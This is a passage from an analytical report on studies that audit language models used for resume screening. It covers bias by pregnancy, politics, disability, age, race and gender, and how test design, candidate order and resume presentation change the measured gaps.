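Their main measure was the true-positive-rate gap, which for teaching is the difference between two groups in how often the model accepted real teachers' resumes. They flagged gaps above 15%, which a caption defines as 15% of the higher group's rate, or 12 percentage points if that rate is 80%. They also applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often randomly dividing the same total number of acceptances between the two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. They counted a probability of 5% or less as significant.

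### Results by model

The table gives true-positive-rate gaps in percentage points, for information technology, teaching and construction in that order. An asterisk marks a significant gap. The figures show the size of each gap but not its direction.

| Comparison | Bard | Claude v1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White or Black name | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.9 | 1.3 / 1.5 / 0.5 | 3.9 / 3.1 / 4.1 |
| Man or woman | 0.4 / 3.3 / 0.9 | 0.4 / 2.5 / 2.2 | 4.5 / 5.8 / 2.3 |
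| Maternity leave or none | 0.4 / 3.8 / 5.6 | 5.8* / 6.4 / 15.2* | 17.1* / 13.5* / 6.0 |
| Pregnant or not | 2.0 / 2.7 / 0.2 | 27.9* / 30.4* / 44.6* | 25.8* / 24.5* / 11.4* |
| Democrat or Republican | 1.6 / 7.4 / 1.5 | 47.1* / 38.7* / 33.9* | 6.6* / 6.5* / 8.2* |

Veldanda and colleagues detected no race or gender gap in any model, but Claude v1 penalized maternity leave and pregnancy and strongly favored Democrats. In an extended test of all 24 job categories, Claude v1 had a significant pregnancy gap in every category and a significant party gap in 23 of them. The pregnancy gap ranged from 23 points in human resources to 67 in automobile jobs. Claude 2 had a much smaller party gap, but its pregnancy gap still reached 26 points.

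Google's Bard was the most even of the three main models and had no significant gaps in the three original categories. Across all 24 categories it had 13 significant gaps, eight of them for maternity leave. That is more than chance would usually produce in 72 comparisons, so the added sentences had some effect on Bard's results. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 had no significant gaps, and the 7-billion-parameter version had three, all below 7 points.

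GPT-3.5 had a significant true-positive-rate gap only for politics in teaching, where it accepted Democratic teachers 30 points more often than Republican ones. Among applicants who were not teachers, it seems to have favored Republicans. Veldanda and colleagues report that the sizes of the gaps in the two groups add up to 59 points, so the gap among non-teachers must be about 29. If both gaps favored Democrats, GPT-3.5 would have accepted Democrats about 29 points more often overall, but the reported overall difference is 11 points. Gaps in opposite directions would produce about that difference, since teachers wrote about 31% of the resumes and 0.69 × 29 − 0.31 × 30 is roughly 11.

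Its pregnancy result has a similar complication. GPT-3.5's overall acceptance rates for pregnant and other women differed by 23 to 32 percentage points, but its true-positive rates (the share of matching resumes it accepted) did not differ significantly. Without any added sentence, it sorted 93.6% of resumes correctly, so it was already rejecting nearly all the mismatched ones and could not have rejected many more. The most likely explanation is that the pregnancy sentence made it accept women for jobs outside their field, which would be a serious error but not a penalty for pregnancy.

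### What reduced Claude's gaps

Veldanda and colleagues repeated the test on Claude v1 with an equal-opportunity-employer statement in the prompt. The pregnancy gaps fell from 28–45 points to 2–5 points. The party gaps hardly changed, and in information technology the gap was still 48 points. Such statements usually list the attributes that federal law protects, which do not include political affiliation. This may be why the statement reduced the pregnancy gaps much more than the party gaps.

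The size of the pregnancy penalty also depended partly on where the statement appeared. In the main experiment, it came at the end of the resume, just before the model had to answer. When the researchers placed it more strategically, Claude v1's pregnancy gaps fell to between 11 and 28 points.

The pregnancy test also lacked a control sentence. Only one of the two resumes compared ended with a personal remark, so Claude may have been reacting partly to how unusual the remark was. Adding a harmless remark to the other resume, such as "Please note that I have recently moved house", would have separated this effect from the effect of pregnancy. The political test is better in this respect because both groups had equally unusual sentences. But comparing the two parties can't show whether Claude rewarded Democrats or penalized Republicans.

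### When the model judged a summary

The gaps mostly disappeared in the two-step process, in which the model judged its own summary of each resume. Among the three main models, the only significant gap left was Claude's pregnancy gap in teaching.

GPT-3.5's summaries usually left out the added sentence, which explains its results. They included the applicant's politics in only 1.67% to 12.75% of cases, depending on the job and the type of name, and pregnancy in 2.5% to 6.25%. They included parental leave more often, in 22.5% to 64.7% of cases, perhaps because it accounts for two years of the work history.

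Claude's summaries kept the pregnancy statement at least 80% of the time, but the gap was significant in only one category. Veldanda and colleagues suggest that a summary makes it easier for the model to focus on relevant information. A summary may also move the statement away from the end of the text, and moving it in full resumes had already reduced the gap.

Bard produced a summary for between 45% and 90% of the resumes with added sentences, and otherwise returned an error message saying that the content was blocked. An employer who used Bard to summarize resumes could have lost applicants without anyone making a decision about them.

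Summarizing is also an unreliable safeguard. Veldanda and colleagues tested Alpaca, a small open model, by adding the sentences to summaries that GPT-3.5 had written, and found significant gaps for maternity leave, pregnancy and political party. So the summaries in the main experiment helped partly because the model that wrote them happened to leave out the sensitive details. The researchers also looked for the reasons for Alpaca's gaps with a technique called contrastive input decoding.

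### How small a gap the study could detect

The large gaps in Claude v1 are far larger than chance could produce. The null result on race and gender is much weaker evidence, and the size of the gap it could have missed depends on the number of resumes.

In information technology there were 120 resumes, each with two White names and two Black names, so the race test compared 240 versions with 240. If a model accepts about 80% of them, the standard error of the difference is

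√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 240) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The test has an 80% chance of a significant result if the true gap is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 10 points. It would detect a 2-point gap less than one time in ten, and detecting that gap reliably would take about 6,300 resumes in each group. Smaller gaps can be significant if the model accepts almost everyone, because acceptance rates then vary less by chance. This is probably why Claude v1's 5.8-point maternity gap was significant.

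Claude 2's race gaps ranged from 3.1 to 4.1 points. None was statistically significant, although all were larger than the 2.1-point gap among the employers in Kline and colleagues' field experiment.

Gao and colleagues also object that the resumes came from real people with different education, experience and skills, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of race from the quality of the candidates. This would be a serious problem if some resumes had only White names and others only Black names, but every resume appeared under each of the four names, so both racial groups had exactly the same qualifications.

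Fisher's test treats the two groups as unrelated samples, so differences between strong and weak resumes add noise and make the test less sensitive. McNemar's test removes that noise and might have detected smaller gaps in the same data. Even so, 240 pairs is only about a hundredth of the number in Gao and colleagues' audit.

### Little recent evidence on politics, parenthood and religion

There is little recent evidence on politics. A search found no paired-resume tests from 2025 or 2026 that state an applicant's party. In its review of earlier hiring tests, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites only Veldanda and colleagues on political affiliation. Keita and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe earlier tests of disability and dialect but none of politics.

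Claude v1's party gap of 34 to 47 points fell to 6 to 8 points in Claude 2, and Bard had no significant party gap in the same three categories. The Claude v1 result is therefore not evidence that language models now favor Democrats.

An and colleagues grouped the states by the 2020 presidential vote, but their prompts contained no political information. Their results therefore show how GPT-3.5's scores differ by state, not by applicants' political views.

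The search found no newer test of parenthood either. The closest is Keita and colleagues' test of the title "Mrs.", which signals that a woman is married. The title changed the estimated salary in only one of their five models, GPT-3.5.

In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed a suitable experiment on religion but have not yet published usable results. A model scores the same resume from 1 to 5 with the applicant identified as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. However, the article labels the numbers in its results table "illustrative placeholders", and the table has no column for hiring. The main measure averages the absolute difference within each pair, and the models run at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation alone would produce a positive score even in a model with no religious bias.

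### Disability

Researchers have tested disability more often, and with recent models. They have signaled it either with an item that a disabled applicant might list, such as a scholarship, or with an outright statement, like the answer to the disability question on many US application forms.

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, used the first kind. They started with the resume of a co-author, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and a real advertisement for a student researcher at a large software company. One version of the resume left out everything related to disability. The other included a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organization, all connected with a disability. GPT-4 then ranked the two. The second version had more achievements and was otherwise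 identical, so an unbiased screener should have preferred it.

GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. The result depended on which disability the items named:

| Disability named | First with GPT-4, of 10 | First with custom version, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

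The custom version was GPT-4 with written instructions to avoid prejudice against disabled people and follow principles of disability justice. It ranked the stronger resume first in 37 of 60 trials. The instructions helped greatly with deafness but made no difference with depression.

The experiment used one resume and one job, and the ten trials in each row repeated the same comparison, so they measure how consistently GPT-4 made that choice but not how often it would make it with other applicants. Even with two identical copies of the resume, GPT-4 declared a tie in only seven of ten trials. Other tests found no penalty for extra awards unrelated to disability, which is good evidence that GPT-4 was reacting to the disability and not to the length of the awards list.

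Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, used the second kind of signal on a much larger scale. They asked five models, GPT-4o-mini and four small open models, to choose one of three candidates with the same name, gender and race. One candidate had declared a disability, one had declared none, and one had declined to answer. All five models chose the candidate who had declared no disability most often in all 16 occupations. GPT-4o-mini chose candidates who declined to answer even less often than those who declared a disability.

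This test almost certainly exaggerates the effect a disability would have in ordinary screening. The profiles contained no work history, and the prompt stated that the candidates had similar qualifications. The disability answer was the only difference between them, so a model that had to choose one had no other basis for the choice.

The best recent evidence puts the same kind of statement into full resumes. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated resumes from labor-market data and added a block that stated the applicant's gender, race and whether they reported a disability. Each model chose between two candidates with different qualifications 70,800 times. The researchers then estimated how much each attribute changed the odds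 of selection:

log(P(select i) / P(select j)) = Σ β × (difference in each attribute) + effects of qualifications and order

For disability, β was −0.066 across the 20 post-trained models. Since exp(−0.066) is 0.94, these models on average selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones. In a choice between two equally qualified people, the disabled candidate would be selected about 48.4% of the time and the other 51.6%. Some models favored disabled candidates.

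Human employers appear to discriminate much more than the models do. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of field experiments in which disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. The two figures are not fully comparable, because employers could contact any number of applicants while the models had to choose one of two, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the models' penalty is milder.

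Prejudiced language in hiring is a concern even when the decision is fair. *ABLEIST* (2025) examined hiring conversations written by language models and found prejudiced content about disability in the output of every model tested. Widely used safety filters flagged none of it. The study did not measure whether the prejudice affected who got the job.

### Did post-training cause the disability penalty?

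Wang and colleagues also compared the same models before and after post-training, which the name-only audits had not done. In ten matched pairs, post-training increased the disability penalty by 152%, the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%.

Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications, so their choices were close to random and every attribute had a small effect. Post-training raised the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty grew by less, so it shrank relative to the weight of education and experience. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew both in absolute terms and relative to those qualifications.

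The training data may be one reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, an open model whose post-training data is public. Examples about how people should treat or perceive disabled people were 22% less common than the equivalent examples about gender and 33% less common than those about race. Nobody has yet retrained the model on more balanced examples to see whether the penalty disappears.

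A second study casts some doubt on the result for race. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten other pairs of models and signaled race with names instead of a statement. Post-training moved callbacks slightly toward Black applicants on average, but almost all of the change came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, which favored White applicants by about 7 points before post-training and were close to neutral afterwards. Post-training may therefore have a larger effect when a resume states race outright, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, than when a name only suggests it.

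### Age

Bone and colleagues found a much more consistent effect for age. They gave each model a job vacancy and two applicants and asked which one to call back. Each applicant's year of college graduation implied an age of either at most 35 or at least 45. Each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations.

All ten post-trained models called back older applicants less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training shifted eight of the ten against older applicants. Granite 4 changed the most, from no difference to a gap of 10 points. These gaps are generally larger than the race gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit, although a forced choice between two applicants tends to magnify a preference.

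The graduation year may also have conveyed more than age. If the graduation date moved back 20 years while the work history stayed the same, the older applicant would seem to have achieved less in a longer career, and a model could have penalized that instead of age itself. An employer using the model would still reject more older applicants, but changing how resumes present dates might then reduce the gap.

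The models tended to agree, so an older applicant would have had difficulty avoiding the effect by applying elsewhere. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the competitor more than half the time. On average, 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

A model's stated opinion about age does not reliably predict such choices. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models how far they agreed that organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then how far they agreed with the reverse. Nine of the ten leaned toward older workers, so an employer who checked for age bias by asking a model's opinion could have concluded that it favored them.

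## How the design of a test changes the result

Bone and colleagues measured age gaps by making each model choose between two applicants. Post-training lowered older applicants' callback rate by 3.6 percentage points on average. When they instead asked each model to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the effect of post-training was in the same direction but only 0.075 points, small enough that a reader who saw only the ratings might have dismissed it.

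Other researchers have varied the form of the answer, the order of the candidates, the strength of the identity cues and the layout of the resume. Some of these choices change the outcome more than the applicant's race or gender does.

### One resume at a time or side by side

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of resumes for jobs in 70 occupations and asked them to choose the better one. One resume in each pair had a man's name and the other had a woman's. Each model evaluated every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and each model significantly favored women.

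The same models then rated each resume alone on a scale from 1 to 10. Women's resumes scored negligibly higher on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any individual model.

Rounding is a likely reason that a forced choice can show bias that scores miss. A model that slightly prefers one of two similar resumes may still give both an 8, but having to choose one reveals the preference and magnifies its effect.

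Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, compared scoring and ranking in five models, using real resumes from ten fields. For scoring, they edited the name or activities on a resume to signal a race or gender and recorded how much the score changed. For ranking, each model ordered five resumes, one from each racial group, from best (1) to worst (5). A model with no racial preference would give every group an average rank of about 3.

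| Group | GPT-4o-mini, change in score | GPT-4o-mini, average rank | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, change in score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.02 | 1.7 | −0.09 | 2.9 |
| Hispanic | +0.03 | 2.6 | −0.09 | 3.1 |
| Asian | −0.02 | 3.2 | −0.11 | 3.2 |
| White | −0.01 | 3.2 | −0.07 | 2.0 |
| Native American | +0.03 | 4.3 | −0.14 | 3.7 |

GPT-4o-mini gave all groups nearly the same scores but ranked them very differently. Resumes with Native American cues tied for the largest increase in score yet got the worst average rank, so ranking did not just magnify a preference already present in the scores. However, the ranked resumes came from different originals, so they differed in quality as well as race. The differences in quality would average out only over many random assignments.

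The gender rankings are harder to trust. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, so it put the man first in 89% of pairs. In Rozado's experiment, a version of the same model favored women. Wen and colleagues do not mention alternating the order of the resumes, so a tendency to choose the first one could have produced the preference for men. GPT-4o's average ranks, 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women, must contain an error or omit some answers, because the average ranks of two candidates should add up to 3.

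### How a cutoff enlarges a small difference

How much a small score difference matters depends partly on how selective the employer is. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10. Group A averages 71 and group B averages 70, and the employer interviews the top 10% of all applicants. The cutoff, c, must satisfy

½ [1 − Φ((c − 71) / 10)] + ½ [1 − Φ((c − 70) / 10)] = 0.10

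where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. The solution is c ≈ 83.3, which is 1.23 standard deviations above group A's average and 1.33 above group B's. About 10.9% of group A and 9.1% of group B score higher than that. A one-point difference in average score has made applicants in group B 16% less likely to get an interview.

| Applicants interviewed | Group A | Group B | Gap, points | Impact ratio |
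|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| Top 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| Top 1% | 1.13% | 0.87% | 0.3 | 0.77 |

As the employer becomes more selective, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the impact ratio falls. With the same scores, the employer would pass the four-fifths rule if it interviewed the top 10% and fail it if it interviewed the top 1%.

The impact ratio also depends on the spread of scores. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, the ratio for the top 10% would be 0.70. Readers therefore can't infer much about hiring from an average score difference unless the auditor also reports the spread and the cutoff.

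### The order of the candidates

Models that compare resumes often favor the one they read first. In Rozado's experiment they chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models had a significant preference for that position. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favored the second.

Men and women appeared equally often in each position, so the two averages are enough to work out how often the models chose each kind of candidate:

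| | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70% | 43% |
| Man | 57% | 30% |

Moving a candidate from second place to first raised the chance of selection by 27 percentage points, while replacing a man's name with a woman's raised it by about 14.

Auditors usually control for order effects by testing both orders. Bone and colleagues, for instance, ran every comparison ten times with the altered applicant first and ten times with that applicant second. This prevents an order effect from looking like a preference for one group, but a strong order effect can still hide such a preference. A model that always chose the first resume would select men and women equally often in a balanced test, even if it would have favored one group when judging each resume separately. An employer who lists applicants only once, perhaps alphabetically or by application date, also doesn't average out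 the order effect.

Even neutral labels can affect which candidate a model chooses. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. This small advantage for men disappeared once each label stood for men and women equally often.

### Whether the model can declare a tie

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested what happens when a model is allowed to call two candidates equal. They wrote 20 resumes for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a closing section about community involvement, activities and interests. In most versions, this section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then compared the resumes.

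When the models had to choose one resume from each pair, they overwhelmingly chose the one that came first. Minority candidates were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared. When the models scored resumes separately, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. In the cutoff example above, a difference that small would give an impact ratio of about 0.98 for the top 10%.

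Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it is certainly misleading as a measure of how strongly the models prefer Anglo candidates. But some employers' software has to choose one candidate, and if the ratio remained after balancing the order, minority candidates would lose more often at those employers. An audit should therefore allow ties only if the employer's system does.

### How strongly the resume signals identity

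A name is a fairly weak signal of gender or race, and stronger signals can produce larger gaps. When Rozado added a line stating each applicant's gender, the share of decisions that favored women rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. Adding pronouns to one of the two names also helped that candidate, whether a man or a woman. The models chose the candidate with pronouns 53.0% of the time.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, compared resumes that indicated race and gender only through names with resumes that stated them explicitly. They gave nine models pairs of equally qualified applicants and allowed them to choose neither. With names alone, the models selected White men in 10% of the relevant pairs and Black men, Black women and White women in 11% or 12%. When awards or memberships stated the applicant's group, the figures rose to 14% for White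 men and 22% to 25% for the other three groups.

Part of that difference may come from the wording of the awards. One template names a "National Association of {Demographic Group} Professionals". Such associations are common for Black professionals and for women, but one for White men would be unusual, and a model might react to the unusual name as well as to the applicant's race.

When an audit changes several cues together, researchers can't tell which one caused a gap. Keita and colleagues separated the name line from the descriptive words in their 300-resume salary test by also combining men's names, titles and pronouns with the female-coded words, and women's with the male-coded words. With all four combinations, the effects of the name line and the words add up to the full difference. The table shows how much the male version raised the salary estimate in the recruiter role, as a percentage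 of the average estimate for the female version.

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive words | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

A test of GPT-4o-mini that changed only the name line would have found no significant gap between men and women, while one that changed every gender cue would have found a gap in favor of men. Both results would be correct. If men and women describe themselves differently, the second result is closer to what applicants would experience, but an employer could not remove that gap by hiding names.

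The racial comparisons had a different problem, because the models might have responded to details other than race. Every version for a given group included the same clause about affiliations, and the Arab, Asian and Hispanic clauses also named a language. Keita and colleagues also asked four models to identify the group that each full profile was meant to suggest. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. In most of the other cases, they answered that they could not tell. The comparison between Black and White versions therefore largely compared a resume that had a clear racial signal with one that did not.

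The instructions also changed the gender gap in salary. The models received the whole resume in every condition, but in one the prompt told them to base the salary only on the name. The gap was larger in that condition for eight of the ten combinations of model and role. With Mistral as the recruiter, it rose from $2,088 to $4,846. Keita and colleagues treat this condition as a stress test, since telling a model to focus on the name may make it more likely to use gender.

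### Same qualifications, different presentation

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured how much a resume's presentation affects screening when the facts stay the same. For each of 17 occupations, they invented six candidates, two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They produced each resume in five forms: ordinary bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, prose polished in the style of an AI writing tool, and text with the kind of damage caused by extracting it from a formatted document with software. An automatic check rejected versions that changed the facts.

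Six small open models scored every resume separately, so the order of candidates could not affect the result. The researchers then compared each pair's scores in the original form with its scores in each of the other forms. Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs of unequal candidates, yet changing the form altered its outcome in 29.6% of all comparisons. The corresponding figures for Mistral-7B were 64.4% and 41.4%.

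The type of change mattered too. In Qwen2.5-7B, damaged layout altered 47.2% of comparisons, AI-style polishing 40.4%, paragraphs 38.0% and extra words 25.2%.

These rates overstate how often a model switched from one candidate to the other, because a change from a tie to a one-point lead also counts. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so their order should be arbitrary. Even if all of those comparisons had changed, they would account for only about 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's 29.6 percentage points. The form of the resume must also have changed the outcome in at least a tenth of the comparisons between unequal candidates.

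The effect could be larger in real hiring, where one applicant may have a polished resume and another a badly extracted one, because the test changed the form of both resumes in a pair together. It could also be smaller, because the models tested were from 2024 and had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be more stable.

Resume presentation can differ between groups. Applicants who write in a second language or can't pay for help may submit less polished resumes. A paired-resume test keeps the presentation identical, so it would miss any disadvantage that arises this way.

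The wording of the employer's instruction can affect the result as much as the wording of the resume. Castleman and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B pairs of equally qualified applicants for software jobs, and it correctly declined to choose in 37% of them. After a person reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, it declined in 89%. The new wording also made the model decline when one applicant was stronger, so it picked the stronger applicant in only 69% of unequal pairs, down from 96%.

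Some results depend less on wording. In Gaebler and colleagues' audit of applications for teaching jobs, the differences between groups remained when the researchers changed the prompts or removed the interview transcripts, according to Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*. In other experiments, gaps that were absent with a simpler prompt appeared when the prompt included realistic details about the hiring company.

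### Checking that a test can detect bias

An audit may find no bias because there is none or because the test could not detect it. A positive control helps distinguish between these explanations. The auditor deliberately biases the model in one condition, for example by instructing it to prefer men, and checks whether the test detects the preference. If it doesn't, finding no bias under ordinary instructions is only weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

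*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 audit of three current models, criticizes earlier studies for rarely confirming that their methods can detect bias. Its own positive control instead tested whether the models responded to differences in candidate quality, and they did. This shows that the models didn't ignore the resumes or treat everyone alike, but it doesn't establish that the test would detect a small response to a name. A deliberately biased condition would check that more directly.

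The audit also included changes meant to provoke bias. It used looser instructions, language about "culture fit" of the kind that real employers use, and weaker candidates, who could be closer to the cutoff. The effects of race and gender remained very small with these changes.

The models consistently preferred applicants who seemed more experienced. Most of that preference came from how the resumes were constructed rather than from age bias, but a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. A test with only formal instructions would have missed it. The one open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

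Auditors can check their statistics in a similar way without querying the model again. They could subtract two points from every score in one group and see whether their analysis detects the difference, though in a small study it often would not.

### Fair treatment and good choices

A screener that tossed a coin for each applicant would select every group at about the same rate. It would pass the four-fifths rule in a large enough pool, and it would be useless for hiring. Castleman and colleagues therefore measure validity, which has two parts in their study. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chooses the more qualified applicant. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose:

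criterion validity = correct choices / all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = decisions not to choose / all equal pairs

To know the right answers, the researchers built the resumes from 186 real job descriptions. A language model wrote a resume that met every requirement, then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications or a stronger one by adding one to three preferred qualifications. For equal pairs, the model reworded a copy of the resume without changing the qualifications, and the researchers added different signals of race and gender to each copy.

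The table shows the results for software engineers. For the middle column, the researchers took real resumes from Reddit and edited them in the same way.

| Model | Chose the stronger, generated resumes | Chose the stronger, real resumes | Declined to choose between equals, generated resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% |
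| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 66% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% |

Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest example of a model that treats groups alike but still screens poorly. It almost never preferred one of two equal applicants, but with real resumes it failed to choose the stronger applicant more than half the time. In nearly all its errors, it made no choice. Llama 3.1 8B made a more harmful kind of error. It chose the weaker applicant in 65% of the unequal pairs it got wrong.

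Small differences in qualifications were hardest to detect. When the resumes differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs across the original set of jobs, depending on which model had written the resumes, and GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90%. When the resumes differed by three, both models chose correctly in at least 98% of pairs.

Some of the recorded errors are debatable. In one pair, the stronger resume differed by a phrase about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models declined to choose. In another, the stronger resume listed a computer science degree, but the job description also accepted equivalent practical experience. A careful recruiter might also have called these applicants equal. Results for the equal pairs are uncertain too, because the resumes were reworded, and a model that chose one applicant may have responded to the wording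 rather than to race or gender.

A model with high criterion validity can still treat demographic groups unequally. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified applicants, the models overall chose White men least often. Claude Sonnet 4 had high criterion validity but selected groups at uneven rates, while GPT-5's rates were nearly equal.

They also report that, when models could decline to choose, those that did choose favored White applicants over Black ones for software engineering jobs. This finding needs checking because the published race figures for those jobs are identical to the gender figures for every model, which suggests a copying error.

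## What the model can infer when names are removed

Employers can delete names from resumes to keep them from affecting decisions. Chen and Xiao note that public employers often remove names, gender and nationality from applications before assessing them. But deleting Emily Walsh's name from her resume leaves the references to Spanish and women's volleyball. Whether such details affect a decision depends on what a model can infer from them and whether it uses the inference.

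### An experiment in Singapore

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on resumes without names. It used Singapore as the setting because the country's ethnic groups differ in languages and customs that a resume might mention. About 74% of residents are Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9% Indian.

The researchers collected 100 job descriptions from 20 occupations, excluding any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a resume with small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that scores could rise as well as fall. The researchers then added a section with four lines, on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, that suggested a man or woman from one of four ethnic groups. They used five versions of this section for each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity. Including the original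 without the section, there were 41 resumes per job and 4,100 in total.

| Group suggested | Languages | Activity | Volunteering | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese man | English, Mandarin | Robotics club (hardware lead) | Repairing electronics | Building PCs |
| Malay woman | English, Malay | Red Crescent Youth | Serving meals at youth programs | Cooking family recipes |
| Indian man | English, Tamil | Cricket team | Coaching underprivileged youths | Cricket, console gaming |
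| Caucasian woman | English, Dutch, French | Equestrian club | Helping disabled people ride | Horse riding, Pilates |

### How well the models guessed

Tan and colleagues first asked models to guess each applicant's gender and ethnicity. They measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall. For Malay applicants, precision is the share of the model's "Malay" guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of Malay resumes that it identifies. The researchers averaged F1 across groups. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, where 1 is perfect.

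People inferred ethnicity from the clues just as easily. In 160 judgments, 32 professionals in Singapore never mistook one ethnic group for another, although they could not decide in six cases.

To find out which lines carried the information, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Lines on the resume | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
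| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Languages were enough to identify ethnicity but said nothing about gender, which the model worked out from the other three lines together.

This test always removed the languages line last, so it could not show whether the other lines would also reveal ethnicity. Chen and Xiao's Sydney experiment, in which every resume listed only English, shows that they can. Nine models identified the suggested background 75.7% of the time from community work, activities and interests alone. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but accuracy with the faintest clues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

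### Which groups did better

Tan and colleagues then used the same resumes for screening. In one test, a model compared each resume that had the extra section with the original, in both orders, and could choose a tie. The table shows average win rates across the 18 models, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
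| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Adding the section helped all four groups, since every win rate against the original resume was above 50%. It helped Chinese applicants most, and the largest difference between groups was 6.9 percentage points. These win rates don't measure how often a Chinese applicant would beat an Indian one.

In the other test, the models scored each resume from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had or shared the top score for a job. That rate differed by 6.3 percentage points on average between the best and worst of the eight groups. Chinese men had the best average rank, 2.25 out of 8, and Malay women the worst, 6.64. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, whereas in the direct comparisons they did so only among Chinese and Caucasian applicants.

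Some gap between the best and worst of eight groups would appear by chance, but the models agreed on the order of the groups much more than chance would explain. Asking the models for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the gaps and may have increased them in some models.

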